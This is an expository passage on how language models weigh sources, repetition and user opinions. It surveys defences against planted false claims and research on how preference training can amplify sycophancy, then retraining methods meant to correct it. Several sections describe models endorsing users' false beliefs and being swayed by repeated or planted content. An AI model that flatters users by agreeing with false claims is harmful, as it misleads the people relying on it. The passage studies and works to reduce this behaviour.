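The simplest defence is to make a model discount everything it reads. Suppose it halves the log-odds shift from every report in the museum example but still counts the three copies separately. The factor for 1958 falls from 8 to 2.8 and the factor for 1962 falls from 7 to 2.6. The wrong year, 1958, is still more probable, at 38% against 35%, and the model loses much of the information in the newspaper's report. General discounting helps only when the model has good prior knowledge. The checklist for statistical flaws had a similar drawback, because it made some models discount valid statistics too.

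A model can also refuse to answer. Chatbots in NewsGuard's audit refused 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, so the share that rejected the claim must have risen from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots became better or worse depends on how harmful a false answer is. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal, the average score hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.30. If a wrong answer loses two points instead, the score fell from 0.15 to −0.05.

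Other defences filter by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose training data excludes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developers also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, because legal suppression in Russia leaves mostly the state's view of them. Blocking a network with a known record of falsehoods removes little of value, but filtering by topic can also remove accurate accounts by people who wrote in Russian despite the risk.

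A model that accepted only established institutions would reject correct reports from individuals. If three residents each remember from separate experience that the museum opened in 1958, and each is right 40% of the time, their reports together multiply the odds by 8. That should outweigh the newspaper, so the model would give the wrong answer. The three residents' posts could look exactly like the blog and its two copies, so no fixed rule about individuals or repetition can handle both cases.

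Adding good evidence avoids much of this trade-off, because it offsets a planted claim without discarding anything. Morgan Wack and colleagues, whose work Abu-Fadel summarises, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose better-known claims, which models would reject more often anyway, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference.

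The evidence also has to reach the model, and the model has to use it. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Web search improved the results only moderately, even though the assessments were online. Giving the models selected evidence directly worked much better, but someone has to collect that evidence and keep it up to date. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, likewise found that chatbots repeated some false claims both before and after it had written about them.

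Companies can correct individual answers faster. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This protects the next person who asks the same question but doesn't change how the model weights its sources.

Even a perfect filter for false statements would miss some manipulation. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) studies pages that are accurate but answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. A company could publish a truthful page about a product that closely matches a common request but lacks one essential feature. To avoid being misled, a model has to check the page against every part of the request, even when the source is reliable.

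## How training sets the weights, and whether it can correct them

A language model learns how to weight its sources during training, and changing those weights usually takes more training. Correcting individual answers, as Microsoft did with Bing, does not change them. A model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Either stage could teach it to give too much weight to a user or a repeated claim.

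### How preference training can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people choose the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

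If the people comparing answers favour those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic. They call an answer sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

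In theory, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its other answers.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and answers that endorse it always score one point higher than answers that correct it. Training with β = 1 raises the rate to 40%, and training with β = 2 raises it to 65%. In both cases, the log-odds of endorsement increase by β times the difference in scores. Good prior knowledge of the subject limits the increase in the rate. If a model with such knowledge endorses the belief only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise the rate to just 2.7%.

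When scores vary, the averages alone can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, 0.3. Weak training with β = 0.2 reduces agreement from 20% to 19.7%, but strong training with β = 1 raises it to 31%, because the few answers that score 3 become much more common.

The scores in turn depend on how people choose between an agreeing answer and a correction. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average them over all pairs. If the reward model can reproduce people's choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in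 nine pairs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win 51% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections get the higher average score.

People might choose an agreeing answer because it sounds more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is common, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

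The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or objection, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but training could still increase agreement overall if the differences in score are larger, or the model is less sure, on the prompts where agreement scored higher. The test is somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model which side to take, whereas the theory concerns the answers a model would give by itself.

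A second test sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others. This is nearly inevitable, since choosing by score usually favours the kind of answer that scores better. More direct evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same model. The version trained on a reward model's scores agreed with false beliefs more often than the version without this training.

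### Rewarding a model for following hints

Shapira and colleagues compare a model before and after training on the same prompt. An evidence weight instead compares two prompts, one with a hint and one without, in the same model. Guo and colleagues connect the two comparisons with an identity for the log-odds of the hinted answer:

effect of the hint after training = A + B − C

- **A, the original response:** the effect of the hint before training.
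- **B, the change from training:** how much training raises the log-odds of the hinted answer when the hint is present.
- **C, the drift:** how much the same training raises the log-odds of that answer when there is no hint.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 25% before training, with or without the hint, so A is 0. After training, its probability is 64% with the hint and 31% without it. B is then about 1.7 and C is about 0.3, so the hint's effect has grown from 0 to about 1.4. A developer who looked only at prompts with hints would measure an increase of 1.7 and overestimate how much the hint's effect had grown.

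Guo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 800 artificial four-choice questions. The model saw only a question's code number and sometimes a hint from one of two sources. One source was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, and the other 47.5%. In the first phase, the model learned to give each source almost exactly the weight its accuracy justified, a log-odds shift of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. In the second phase, the researchers rewarded the model equally for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint.

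After the second phase, a hint from the uninformative source considerably raised the probability of the answer it named, though the better source still had more influence. With this experiment's reward and penalty, ideal training would have raised the log-odds of every hinted answer by 1.67. Without drift, the uninformative source would then have carried as much weight as a source that is right 64% of the time, and the better source as much as one that is right 83% of the time.

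The difference between the two sources would have remained 1, because ideal training with equal rewards adds the same amount to both. The mechanism could therefore explain why a hint from a dog, or from a predictor no better than chance, influences a language model at all. It does not by itself explain why Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B responded so little to differences in stated accuracy. These models may never have learned to use the accuracy figures, or some other part of their training may have weakened their response to them.

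The experiment also suggests why some questions make a model more responsive to every source. Prompts without hints did not appear in the second phase, but the answers to them drifted because the model uses the same parameters for prompts with and without hints. The drift varied by question but was the same for both sources. As a result, the effects of the two sources correlated at about 0.8 across questions, which fell to 0.32 when the researchers removed the contribution of drift. In a second version, where the questions already differed in responsiveness before the reward phase, removing drift lowered the correlation only from 0.91 to 0.87.

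These results show that rewarding hint-following can make a worthless source persuasive, but not that this happened in the language models people use. Guo and colleagues built the reward into an artificial task, and they had no copies of Qwen3.5-2B or Gemma 4-E2B from different stages of training in which to measure A, B and C. Models may also respond strongly to hints before hint-following is rewarded, since Llama 3 8B gave users considerable weight even before instruction training in the tests by Li, Chu and colleagues. Measuring the same hints in one model before and after preference training would show how much each stage contributes.

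### Source reliability during training

A model can also learn more from some sources than from others. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained language models on statements linking invented names to real people. Each statement had one of two meaningless tags, and only statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. They then trained the models on statements about new names, using both tags but no questions. When asked about these names, the models made more use of the statements with the first tag.

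The models were not told what the tags meant, but they had apparently learned which tag marked useful statements, and this affected how much they learned from later statements. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

A publisher's name or web address might work like a tag, leading a model to learn more from a reliable newspaper than from an unreliable blog. This would be useful, but it would also give forged names more influence, and the effect would be hard to trace because a training document can affect a model's answers without appearing in the prompt. The small experiment shows that models can learn this way, but its tags are a much cleaner signal than real publishers' names, so it is unclear how much this happens in ordinary training.

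### What a correction should teach

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy based on the theory of preference training, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example where agreement scores one point higher, a penalty of one point would keep the rate of agreement at its original 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score when choosing the best of several answers.

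The penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and during training someone must know which beliefs are false. The penalty also only returns agreement to its earlier level, which may already have been too high. The trained model might learn to recognise common misconceptions without learning how much weight to give a user's claims.

Other researchers have retrained models to weigh evidence more directly. Atwell and colleagues targeted sycophancy, and Schuster and colleagues targeted repetition. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained models to use the lineage of reports (*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, 2026). Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained them to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

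| Study | Retrained models | Answer that the training teaches | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atwell and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | The model's own most consistent probabilities | Same three kinds of task |
| Schuster and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | The original model's answer without repetition | Subjects and types of source |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini | The exact posterior, unaffected by copies | Topics, wordings, chains of copies, priors and track records |
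| Qiu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | The best guess of an exact Bayesian calculation | Hotel booking and web shopping |

As with false documents, a test of any of these corrections must include cases where the model should change its answer. Otherwise, a model that ignores every user or every second report will pass.

### Training against sycophancy and repetition

Atwell and colleagues tried two training methods on Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, they selected the 600 problems on which the model's answer, with no opinion in the prompt, came closest to the answer implied by its own prior and likelihoods. They then trained the model to give the same answer whether the prompt attributed the belief to nobody, a third person or the user. In the second, they gave the model two candidate probabilities and trained it to favour the more Bayesian one. The table shows the log-odds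 shifts when the model states one probability for each prompt.

| Version | From nobody to a third person | From a third person to the user | From nobody to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| First method | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Second method | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The first method nearly removed the difference between the user's influence and a third person's, partly by making the third person more influential. When the researchers instead sampled five answers, the user's opinion shifted the model by 0.77 after this training, up from 0.51 before it. A developer who measured only the user effect would have missed this increase. The evidence of a real improvement is stronger for the second method, which reduced the user effect and the total shift under both ways of asking.

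Both methods also brought the model's answers closer to those its own estimates implied. However, the first method teaches the model to give opinions no weight, because the correct answer is the same whoever holds the belief, and a model that learned this perfectly would ignore a well-informed user.

Schuster and colleagues tried a different way to reduce the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B. They gave the original model two conflicting tables and gave a copy the same tables with one repeated, then trained the copy to match the original's answer probabilities. They also trained the copy to keep its answers close to the original's on prompts without repetition. The training data covered only 12 fictional subjects, with newspapers and named people as sources, while the tests used 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources.

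Showing the table without a source twice shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 percentage points. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, 79.2% less. The model's preference for a government agency over a table with no source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. These results also depended on prompting the retrained model to consider the credibility of sources, so training alone does not account for the whole improvement.

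The effect on new types of source suggests that the model learned more than a rule about newspapers. It may still have learned only to ignore a second identical table. In training, the extra table was always a copy, so the model had no examples in which a second report deserved more weight. After training, it also treated separate tables from two social media users more like one table naming both users. That is right if one user copied the other, but wrong if they made separate observations.

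### Training on copies and new evidence together

Huang and colleagues' training problems concern yes-or-no facts, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gives the prior, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and the origin of every report. An extra report only passes on an earlier one in some versions of a problem and adds a new measurement in others.

The experiment compared two kinds of training. Basic training teaches the exact posterior for seven versions of each problem. Full training adds more versions and three requirements: copies should not change the answer, new evidence should have the same effect however many copies come before it, and the order of reports should not matter. The next table gives results averaged over three training runs, with the first two rows in log-odds.

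| Result | Qwen3-4B, basic | Qwen3-4B, full | Phi-4-mini, basic | Phi-4-mini, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer after eight copies (correct: 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Response to the difference between a copy and a new report (correct: 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

After basic training, eight copies of a report moved Qwen3-4B about as far as one new report should if its source is right 73% of the time. The last row is the best evidence that full training taught more than caution. It compares two reports that have the same author and the same answer, and differ only in whether the prompt describes them as a copy or a new measurement. A model that had only learned to ignore later reports would have scored close to zero.

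The comparison favours full training in one respect, because none of the seven versions in basic training contained a copied report. Some of the improvement may come from seeing copies at all, rather than from the requirements that Huang and colleagues added. A fairer comparison would give both models the same versions and teach one of them only the correct probability for each version.

Full training also improved how the models responded to new evidence when the test used unfamiliar topics, wordings and chains of copies. It did so even when the priors and track records took values that had not appeared in training, but the models' probabilities were then less accurate than after basic training. The models seem to have learned a fairly general rule for when to change an answer, while their calculations still depended partly on numbers they had seen in training.

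Huang and colleagues also simulated people passing a model's answers back to it. The more confident the model was, the more copies of its answer it received in the next round. Full training reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. The simulated people followed a fixed rule, so the result shows that the training can slow this kind of feedback, but not how much difference it would make with real users.

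In every test, the prompt correctly stated where each report came from. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell a first-hand report from one that someone has passed on. Four models did so perfectly, but others mistook relayed reports for first-hand ones, and small open models labelled nearly everything as hearsay. A small model trained to use a report's lineage may therefore still need software or a more capable model to supply it.

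### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Qiu and colleagues trained models to learn from a series of observations. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses one of three flights. The model predicts the choice, then sees the correct answer, which it can use to infer what the user cares about, such as price or the number of stops. The researchers created 624 simulated users with different preferences and used Bayes' rule to calculate the ideal prediction for each.

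This calculation predicted 58% of choices correctly after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and the original Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did about the same.

The researchers then trained one version of each model on the user's actual choices and another on the Bayesian calculation's best guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds, the version trained on guesses was more accurate for all three models: 76% versus 61% for Gemma, 75% versus 62% for Llama and 68% versus 53% for Qwen. This is probably because the best guesses always follow from the evidence, so a model can learn from them what to conclude from limited information. A user's first choice often cannot be predicted from the evidence.

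The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and to web shopping with real products, where the ideal answer is hard to calculate. The models had therefore probably not just memorised answers about flights. However, a model could make better recommendations without forming anything like a belief about the user.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside the retrained models. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from Gemma 2 9B's internal activity, and did so more accurately in the version trained on Bayesian guesses than in the one trained on actual choices.

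They then inserted a pattern representing a particular preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have and otherwise stayed the same. Averaged over these two kinds of case, the version trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the version trained on actual choices, which is close to chance. A random pattern of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on what the pattern represented.

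The researchers also calculated the best flight directly from the preferences they had read out of each model. For the model trained on guesses, this calculation agreed with the ideal one 86% of the time, and the model's own recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time. For the other version, the figures were 78% and 69%. The model trained on guesses therefore used nearly everything it had inferred, and most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only the flight task, so it is not clear whether the same beliefs also produced the improvement in hotel booking and shopping.

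These results are the strongest evidence here that training can teach a model to draw conclusions from evidence, but the models were trained on an easy kind of evidence. The simulated users always chose the flight they liked best, so the models didn't need to learn to judge whether a source was reliable. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the models with some random choices mixed in, the recommendations matched the ideal calculation significantly less often with three random choices, but not with only one. Replacing the users' choices with reports from sources of different accuracy would test whether the same method can also teach models to judge reliability.
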